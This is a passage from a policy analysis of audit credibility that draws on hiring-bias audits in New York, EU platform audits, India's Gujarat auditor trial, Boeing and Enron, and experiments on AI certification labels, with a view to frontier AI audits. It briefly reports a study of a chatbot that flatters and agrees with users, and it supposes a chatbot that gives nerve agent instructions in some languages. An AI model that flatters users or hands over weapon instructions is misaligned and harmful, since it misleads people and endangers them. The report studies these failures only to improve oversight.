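Under the four-fifths rule, which the hypothetical lender could have adopted, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under another law.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how many employers had published audits a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, they counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit. The sample came mostly from companies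 that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for shops and warehouses.

Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can know whether the other 95 per cent broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has never heard of the law, or is hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

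Frontier developers will find it harder to make this argument in Illinois, where coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue can't avoid coverage by describing its internal procedures differently. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many developers will comply.

### What the published audits leave out

Employers may also publish selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

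Lawyers could have advised employers to ignore the law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for doing so at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Their data fit the theory that employers hide bad results, but the data can't prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. The later figure shows that many employers published unflattering numbers despite the risk of lawsuits.

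The ratios are often uncertain because, in 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 20 more people had applied for the job in the example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 and the ratio 1. Either result is consistent with the published 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

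Some audits could not have found bias. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Another auditor's test data gave every group the same selection rate. A third auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These practices come close to audit-washing, although the law permits much of what the auditors did.

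Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can conceal. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022, before the city began enforcing its law. Software from one company, pymetrics, assessed all the applicants through online games. It recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably above the usual threshold of 0.8.

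Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as federal guidelines on discrimination do. In 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, inspected seven of the company's models and supported the company's claim that it constrained its models to avoid such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues had far more data, and their contract did not let pymetrics edit or veto their findings.

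Averages can mislead an auditor of frontier models in the same way. The chatbot that gives usable nerve agent instructions in 2 per cent of attempts overall might do so in 40 per cent of attempts in one language and almost never in others. An auditor who reported only the average would be accurate but miss the failure an attacker is most likely to exploit.

### How the city enforced its law

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the agency in charge, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", had received no new resources for the law, and had not had a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

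The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The agency had examined audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The staff also made test complaints by phone to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

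The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it waits for complaints and loses most of them on the way, so it would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they would gain from tougher enforcement, but their account of the review agrees with DLA Piper's.

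Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency could act proactively and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, much of the failure came from how the city enforced the law.

Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city agency in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive investigations and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities.

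New York's law included fines from the beginning, but employers had little reason to expect one. Illinois risks a similar problem because its Attorney General will receive redacted reports on highly technical subjects, and a regulator who can't tell a careful audit from a careless one will accept both as compliance.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess compliance to "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Under the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must include recommendations and a timetable with any opinion other than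 "positive". The platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify in writing why it has not.

The platform chooses its auditor, as developers will in Illinois, but the European rules on independence are stricter. Both sets of rules ban fees that depend on the result, but the European rules also exclude any firm that has sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or has audited it for more than ten years in a row.

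*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first round of reports, which the platforms published in late 2024. It compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on whether users can understand and control what the platform recommends, whether it profiles children for advertising, and whether it targets advertisements using sensitive personal data. The auditors used very different methods to check the same legal requirements and reached different conclusions. The paper also found that the audits lacked technical depth where the platforms relied on AI.

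The auditors' professional background partly explains this. They worked under ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, get confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit a rule such as requiring two managers to sign every large payment, because a rule that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a recommendation system responds differently to each user and changes constantly, so auditors may learn little about what a 15-year-old sees by reading a document that describes the system.

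TikTok tells users why it has shown them a video. Research that Solarova and colleagues cite found that, for accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that explanations exist would miss this problem, but could discover it by creating a test account. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run such tests on a large scale, with simulated users.

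The law's vagueness also explains some of the disagreement. It requires platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations without defining the phrase, and it requires only that an auditor's evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. When each auditor has to invent a benchmark, one platform may receive a better opinion than another more because of the auditors than because of the platforms. Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards would also have drawbacks, since platforms differ and their algorithms change.

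It is also unclear whether audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have driven enforcement. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over matters including its misleading blue check marks. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit.

These audits are the closest in this section to the ones Illinois will require, because they are annual, the company picks the auditor, and the criteria leave much to judgement. Large accounting firms may well bring the same methods to frontier developers. Solarova and colleagues studied four platforms and a few articles of the law, and did not measure whether the audits made the platforms safer.

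### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires certain industrial plants to have outsiders audit their air and water pollution every year. The plant normally picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports illegal emissions may lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of an alternative to plants choosing and paying their own auditors. The trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The rest kept the existing arrangement. In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a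 central pool. Independent teams remeasured pollution at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, when 59 per cent did. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

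The plants also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This improvement is modest compared with the change in the auditors' honesty, but it is the study's most important result because it shows that better audits changed what the plants did as well as what the reports contained.

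Plants were chosen at random for the new system, so the two groups were alike at the start and the reform is the only plausible cause of the difference. The study provides little evidence about which part of the reform mattered most, because the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecking together. Auditors might have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, because a second team might repeat their readings, or both.

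The result also depends on two conditions that don't yet hold for AI developers. First, a second team could check a pollution reading with the same equipment, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safety committee has real authority. Second, Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants. Random assignment would achieve little with five frontier developers and three qualified auditors, some of whom might have worked for a rival developer the year before.

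The rechecks would transfer better to AI audits. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, or reread the same committee minutes. It would not need to repeat the whole audit, because an auditor who doesn't know which part someone will check has a reason to be careful with all of it. Central payment would transfer too, and it resembles the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. Gujarat's old system also supports the concern that an auditor's hope of being hired again can be enough to corrupt a report.

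### Companies that report themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and prevent a recurrence. The agency waives or reduces the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. This voluntary policy is the closest equivalent to the proposal that AI developers audit themselves and tell the government what they find.

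In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied plants that had committed to police themselves. On average, these plants had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects at plants that had mostly obeyed the law, but no evidence of either effect at plants with more problematic histories, which most needed to improve.

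Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined American plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

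These findings are less secure than the Gujarat results because companies chose whether to take part. A plant that volunteers might have improved anyway because it already had new managers or better equipment. Researchers also disagree about what makes companies come forward. Some find that companies do so when they fear getting caught, while others find no sign that inspections lead to more disclosures.

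*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies reported with those regulators found. More than 90 per cent of the self-reported cases from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping, such as a missing form, and the typical case was minor. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations because the discount was too small. They may also have found more paperwork errors because these are easier to spot than a leak. Either way, a regulator who relied on these disclosures would have had a misleading picture of the pollution.

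This research supports letting AI developers with good records do more of their own checking, as long as an outside party keeps monitoring them. It gives little support to the White House Accord's approach, in which companies promise to police themselves and no regulator is required to check. The EPA could identify plants with clean records from years of inspections, but no government has inspected frontier developers for long enough to know which are reliable.

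### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, the company pays these employees, but they represent the FAA when they do this work. They have legal authority as well as the inside knowledge that supporters of internal auditing value.

The arrangement failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. The House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated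 unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities had already concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so nobody there could easily see the whole danger.

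In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives and allows fines for manufacturers that interfere with them. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. One failure does not show that delegation makes aviation more dangerous overall, but the official findings do show that expert insiders can know about a hazard and keep it from the regulator. An AI developer's internal auditors could do the same if managers who want to launch a model also set the auditors' pay. METR's staff at Anthropic are better protected from this pressure because Anthropic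 does not employ them, but they have no authority to withhold approval.

### Financial audits after Enron

The energy company Enron had an external audit every year, as the law required, and still collapsed in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. A client in that position could withdraw more than half of the auditor's income from it without changing auditors.

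The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept the audit mandate but changed the rules for auditors. They may no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hires the auditor, and the partner in charge must be replaced after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their new auditors. This suggests that oversight can raise quality by driving out weak auditors, although AI has few auditors to lose. The reforms did not make audits reliable, however. In 46 per cent of the audits that the board's inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough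 evidence for some part of its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

### Mandate, independence and enforcement

None of these cases compares companies that had to have an audit with similar companies that did not. In Gujarat, the law required audits of every plant in the trial, so the experiment measured the effect of changing the auditor's incentives, not of the mandate. New York's law gave the public more than a hundred audits that employers had little other reason to publish, but nobody knows whether it has reduced discrimination, because nobody has a comparable record of hiring before the law. The claim that a mandate by itself makes products safer is therefore supported more by reasoning than by measurement.

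The evidence on independence is much firmer. It comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat and is consistent with what happened at Enron and Boeing. Gujarat's auditors could take correct readings, Andersen could see Enron's books, and Boeing's engineers knew about the simulator session, but they all had reasons not to report what they knew. Access to the facts was not the main problem in any of these cases, and giving AI auditors more access would not remove such reasons.

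New York's problem was mainly enforcement. The law already required independent auditors, but the city did little when their audits were missing or poor. Short and Toffel similarly found that self-policing was more likely to be genuine where regulators kept up their surveillance. Auditors also need to know what counts as a pass, even when they are independent and face a strong regulator. The first auditors of the platforms in Europe had to decide much of that for themselves.

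This evidence suggests that the main weakness of the audits Illinois will require from 2028 is that developers choose and pay their auditors. The state could partly address this by paying a second team to repeat a random part of each audit, while still letting developers choose their own auditors. The law would have to change to give the second team access to unredacted documents, because the Act gives them only to the auditor the developer has hired.

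## Whether people trust an internal audit they cannot check

In Gujarat, auditors wrote more honest reports once the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them. But people may doubt a developer's internal audit even if it is honest, or trust it with little reason to. Publishing the findings or bringing in an outside auditor could change how trustworthy an audit is, how much people trust it, or both.

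### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 developers each build one AI system, and 80 of the systems are safe. Every developer has internal auditors who catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems and never fail a safe one, so they find 16 of the 20 unsafe systems. An outsider who knows these figures but has seen no audit reports should be 80 per cent confident that any one system is safe.

If every developer publishes what its auditors find, 84 systems get a clean report, and 80 of those are safe. A clean report then raises the outsider's confidence that a system is safe to 80 ÷ 84, or about 95 per cent. If developers instead hide half of the 16 bad findings by publishing clean reports, 12 of the 92 systems with clean reports are unsafe, and confidence rises only to 80 ÷ 92, or about 87 per cent.

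| Bad findings that developers hide | Unsafe systems with a clean report | All systems with a clean report | Chance that a system with a clean report is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 84 | 95 per cent |
| Half | 12 | 92 | 87 per cent |
| All | 20 | 100 | 80 per cent |

If developers hide every bad finding, all 100 systems have clean reports, and an outsider learns nothing from reading one, even though the auditors are as skilled as before.

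Let *s* be the share of systems that are safe, *c* the share of unsafe ones that auditors catch, and *h* the share of bad findings that developers hide. Confidence that a system is safe after a clean report is then *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*(1 − *h*))). Better auditing cannot make up for hiding many bad findings. If 80 per cent of systems are safe and developers hide half of the bad findings, auditors who catch every unsafe system raise confidence only to 89 per cent. An outside auditor with less access, who caught only 60 per cent of unsafe systems but published everything, would raise it to 91 per cent.

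Developers that hide bad findings also hurt honest ones. Suppose half of developers publish everything, the other half hide every bad finding, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. A sensible reader would be 87 per cent confident after any clean report. A clean report from an honest developer justifies 95 per cent confidence, but the developer cannot prove that it published everything.

Hiding bad findings does more damage when more systems are unsafe. If only 50 of the 100 systems were safe, a clean report would raise confidence that a system is safe to 83 per cent if developers published every finding, but to about 63 per cent if they hid half of the bad ones. Nobody knows the true figures for frontier models.

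Some companies hide a bad result by publishing nothing, as several New York employers did after paying for an audit. This gives readers a reason to doubt companies without a report, but not to trust published clean reports any less.

An outside auditor's report can also be nearly worthless. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent did. If they never wrongly accused a plant, 93 of every 100 plants got a clean report, and only 41 of those deserved it. A clean report therefore raised the chance that a plant was obeying the limit from 41 per cent to 44 per cent, which made the auditors' reports barely more informative than those of developers who hide everything.

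The points above concern an audit's value as evidence for outsiders, but a private audit can also make systems safer. If developers quietly repaired all 16 of the unsafe systems their auditors found, 96 of the 100 systems would be safe, whatever the auditors reported. Outsiders without access to the findings would not be able to see those repairs, however.

### Where the claim about credibility comes from

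Researchers often write that outsiders do not find internal audits credible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson state in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that these audits are "not perceived as credible and independent by external stakeholders and the general public". They think this is partly because companies audit themselves in different ways and rarely share the results with outsiders. For the quoted claim, they cite two works from 2022, neither of which measured anyone's trust in an audit.

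In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) propose a set of questions for examining hiring software. They write that internal audit bodies have "less external credibility but better access". They explain that internal auditors have an incentive to see the company perform well, but they cite no survey or experiment on credibility. Chowdhury was then in charge of machine learning ethics at Twitter, so this judgement may reflect experience of how outsiders treat a company's own checks.

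Sloane and colleagues also expect outside auditors to protect their reputations by doing good work, even when the audited company pays them. But in Gujarat, most of the clean reports were false, which suggests that reputation can be a weak safeguard.

Their main argument is that even an honest, fully published audit can mislead people who assume it checked whether the tool works. Some vendors claim their hiring tools can judge a candidate's trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview, an idea with little scientific support. Such a tool could select men and women at equal rates and pass a bias audit even if its scores revealed nothing about who would do the job well.

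The other work, *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"* (Sloane and Zakrzewski, 2022), examines how start-ups put ethics into practice. Sloane and Zakrzewski interviewed 64 people, of whom 64 per cent were founders or co-founders, 30 per cent were employees, and the rest represented start-up associations or accelerators. They did not survey customers, regulators or the public about audits.

The interviews give outsiders some grounds for doubt. At one start-up, employees scored potential clients in a spreadsheet, and a three-person ethics council discussed the borderline cases, but the founders still made every decision. The company saw the process partly as a way to attract talented people it could not pay well. Across the start-ups, Sloane and Zakrzewski found that companies also used responsibility as marketing, to look reliable to clients who understood AI poorly. A company that uses its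 ethics work to impress clients has a reason to present that work favourably. The interviews did not address whether clients believe what these companies tell them.

According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, also calls internal auditing inherently untrustworthy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers should test their own models but "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". These arguments concern what people should believe and are not evidence of what people actually believe. The calculation above supports the arguments when outsiders cannot tell how much a developer hides.

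### Experiments with certification labels

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on labels, which tell people in a few words or a logo that an AI system has passed a check. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as deciding on a loan. They answered the question "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?" on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 100 (complete trust).

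Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that companies can earn by passing an outside audit against 35 criteria. They rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, from 36 to 64 in the hiring scenario. Scharowski and colleagues classed the effects as small for low-stakes uses and medium for high-stakes ones.

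The study had no comparison group that rated twice without seeing a label. Some people may have guessed the purpose and raised their second rating to match. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting participants, though the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by randomly deciding who saw a label. Their largest experiment had 846 participants, recruited to represent the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read about a fictional AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Some read that it had a label from "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness", and others read that it had no label.

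On a seven-point scale, the label raised agreement with statements about the system's ability, such as "MyJob is competent", by about 0.8 points, and with statements about its goodwill and integrity by roughly 0.9 to 1 point. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the effect on trust was about the same whether the stakes were high or low.

The systems in this experiment were fictional, so the label could not reflect any real difference in safety. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues compared a simple label with one that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The list raised ratings of the system's ability by a further 0.55 points, although participants saw no test results showing that the system met the requirements. A developer could get much the same benefit from a superficial audit with a well-designed label as from a thorough audit, at least until something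 went wrong.

Labels do not always increase trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (*Formal verification for robo-advisors*, 2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group learned nothing about any checks on the bank's automated adviser. Another learned that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and a third learned that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their investment preferences. A comparison group had a certified human adviser.

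Tausch and colleagues expected trust to rise with the strength of the check, but the checks had almost no effect. The main exception was that they changed how well people thought they understood the adviser. Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 study led by Wischnewski, which found that AI certification labels had no effect.

A possible explanation is that labels raise trust only when people start out doubtful. This fits the Swiss survey, where trust rose more for the high-stakes uses that people had trusted less. It fits the British experiment less well, since the stakes made no significant difference to the label's effect there.

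The result for the mathematical proof is more troubling for anyone who hopes better audits will earn more trust. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover a limited number of cases, a proof can cover every possible input. It could guarantee, for example, that a cautious customer never gets a high-risk portfolio. But most people cannot follow such a proof, so to them it looks much like any other assurance.

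Participants' trust changed substantially when they later heard whether their investment had succeeded. A single result may be luck, so they were responding strongly to weak evidence, although they had hardly responded to strong evidence. The catastrophes that frontier AI laws address are rare, so people would have almost no experience to learn from, and years without a disaster could make a careless developer look safe.

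These experiments compared an outside check with no check, and none included a system that its own developer had audited, so they cannot show whether people would trust an internal audit less than an external one. They also don't separate the effect of keeping an audit private from the effect of using in-house auditors. To separate the two, researchers would have to show four groups the same clean result and vary only whether the auditors were employees and whether outsiders could inspect the evidence.

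### Who people want to do the checking

The Swiss survey asked participants, "who do you think should be responsible for awarding such a label?", and let them answer in their own words. The researchers coded 49 per cent of the answers as government, 37 per cent as a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent as a company. The rest included ethics committees and consumer groups.

This is the closest the survey comes to measuring distrust of self-assessment, but "company" could mean a private auditing firm as well as the developer. If participants meant any company, the result also suggests distrust of the arrangement in Illinois, where a developer may hire a commercial auditor. In 12 separate interviews, participants stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess, which would rule out an auditor paid by the developer.

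Brundage and colleagues cite recent polling suggesting that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment and direct government testing. The Swiss participants put government first, but they were asked about awarding a label rather than testing a model, and the two publics may also view their governments differently. Both groups favoured someone other than the developer, but their first choices differed.

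Some people accept self-certification by developers. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found mixed preferences between certification by the developer and by a third party, though interviews cannot establish how common each view is.

People who prefer independent experts may still trust a developer's own audit when they come across one. Someone who tells a pollster that outsiders should test AI may feel reassured by an announcement that a chatbot has "passed a rigorous safety audit", without asking who the auditor was. An applicant to the hypothetical lender might read that the credit model had passed a fairness audit and never learn that the lender chose the limit after seeing the six-point gap.

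Short labels exist because few people have the time or knowledge to study an audit report, but some people may not want to read even a label. One Swiss interviewee admitted to often skipping such messages and dismissed the label's criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". In the experiments, researchers showed participants the label and then asked about trust, so the label probably has less effect on people who scroll past it.

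Those who do read the criteria may misunderstand them. Eleven of the 12 interviewees thought the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of its definition of "fair user interaction". Some also worried that a label could encourage "blind trust" because it did not show how accurate the AI was. In the survey, 81 per cent preferred AI with a label but only 55 per cent thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, so apparently many people welcomed a label that they knew left out something they cared about.

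### When openness costs trust

Clean reports would deserve more trust if developers published all their findings, but publishing an unfavourable finding can make people trust a product less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw only a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about the flattery, with or without an explanation of its effects.

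In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), the plain notice made no detectable difference, but both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered trust in its performance by 0.11, below the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. People also became slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

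The chatbot did flatter people, so trusting it less was reasonable. But a rival with the same flaw and no warning would keep its users' trust. A developer that publishes its auditors' bad findings could therefore lose customers to one that hides them, even if the honest developer's product is safer. A law requiring both to publish would remove this disadvantage. The experiment measured trust in the chatbot, not in its developer, so it does not show whether admitting a flaw makes people more willing to believe the developer's next report.

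The warnings had little effect on how much people followed the chatbot's advice. People may report less trust in a system yet keep relying on it. The investment study suggests a similar gap between what people say and do. Participants reported much the same trust in each automated adviser, but the median amount they handed over was higher for the one with a mathematical proof. That difference was only descriptive, so it may be due to chance.

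Labels can also reduce trust in other developers. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen one AI system with a label trusted an unlabelled system less. This could push developers to seek certification, which would be useful if the audits were thorough. But it would also penalise a developer that had not paid for a label, even if its internal auditors had carefully found and repaired every serious flaw. The researchers told participants that the second system had no label, whereas real customers would have to notice this themselves.

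A missing label is as hard to interpret as a missing audit report, so Scharowski and colleagues suggest combining labels with other information, such as accuracy figures. Too many competing labels would make labels even harder to interpret, since few people will learn which ones require a serious audit. One interviewee drew a comparison with organic food, which had so many labels that shoppers could hardly tell them apart.

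### Clients, investors and regulators

Professional readers might judge audits differently from the public. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries that found audits make a company's claims seem more credible than self-reporting alone. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) asserts that passing an audit raises investors' confidence in AI companies. This is plausible because an investor stands to lose money on a hidden flaw and can afford to hire an expert to read the report.

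Investors' stated views on certificates may not predict how they behave. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of two large surveys, in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. In their own experiment, which measured whether a certificate changed participants' ratings, certification made almost no difference to trust. Survey respondents who are asked what matters to them may give the answer that sounds responsible.

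Regulators and large clients may be able to demand the evidence behind a report, an advantage that no label can give the public. An official who can read the auditors' notes, rerun a test and interview the engineers does not have to take a clean report on trust. An internal audit can be useful to such a reader even if the developer's staff did all the work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) makes a related case for giving outside auditors secure access to a developer's private information.

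An external audit deserves more confidence than an internal one only under certain conditions. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and if failing an audit has meaningful consequences. *Outsider Oversight* warns that companies may ignore the results of outside audits.

Outsiders could also check a sample of internal audits. Suppose that the 100 developers hide half of their bad findings, and that an independent team reopens a quarter of the audits at random and exposes anything hidden. The team would expose about two of the eight hidden findings, which would raise the confidence that a clean report justifies from 87 per cent to 89. Deterrence would bring a larger benefit. If developers stopped hiding findings for fear of exposure, a clean report would again justify 95 per cent confidence, even though their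 own staff still carried out every audit.
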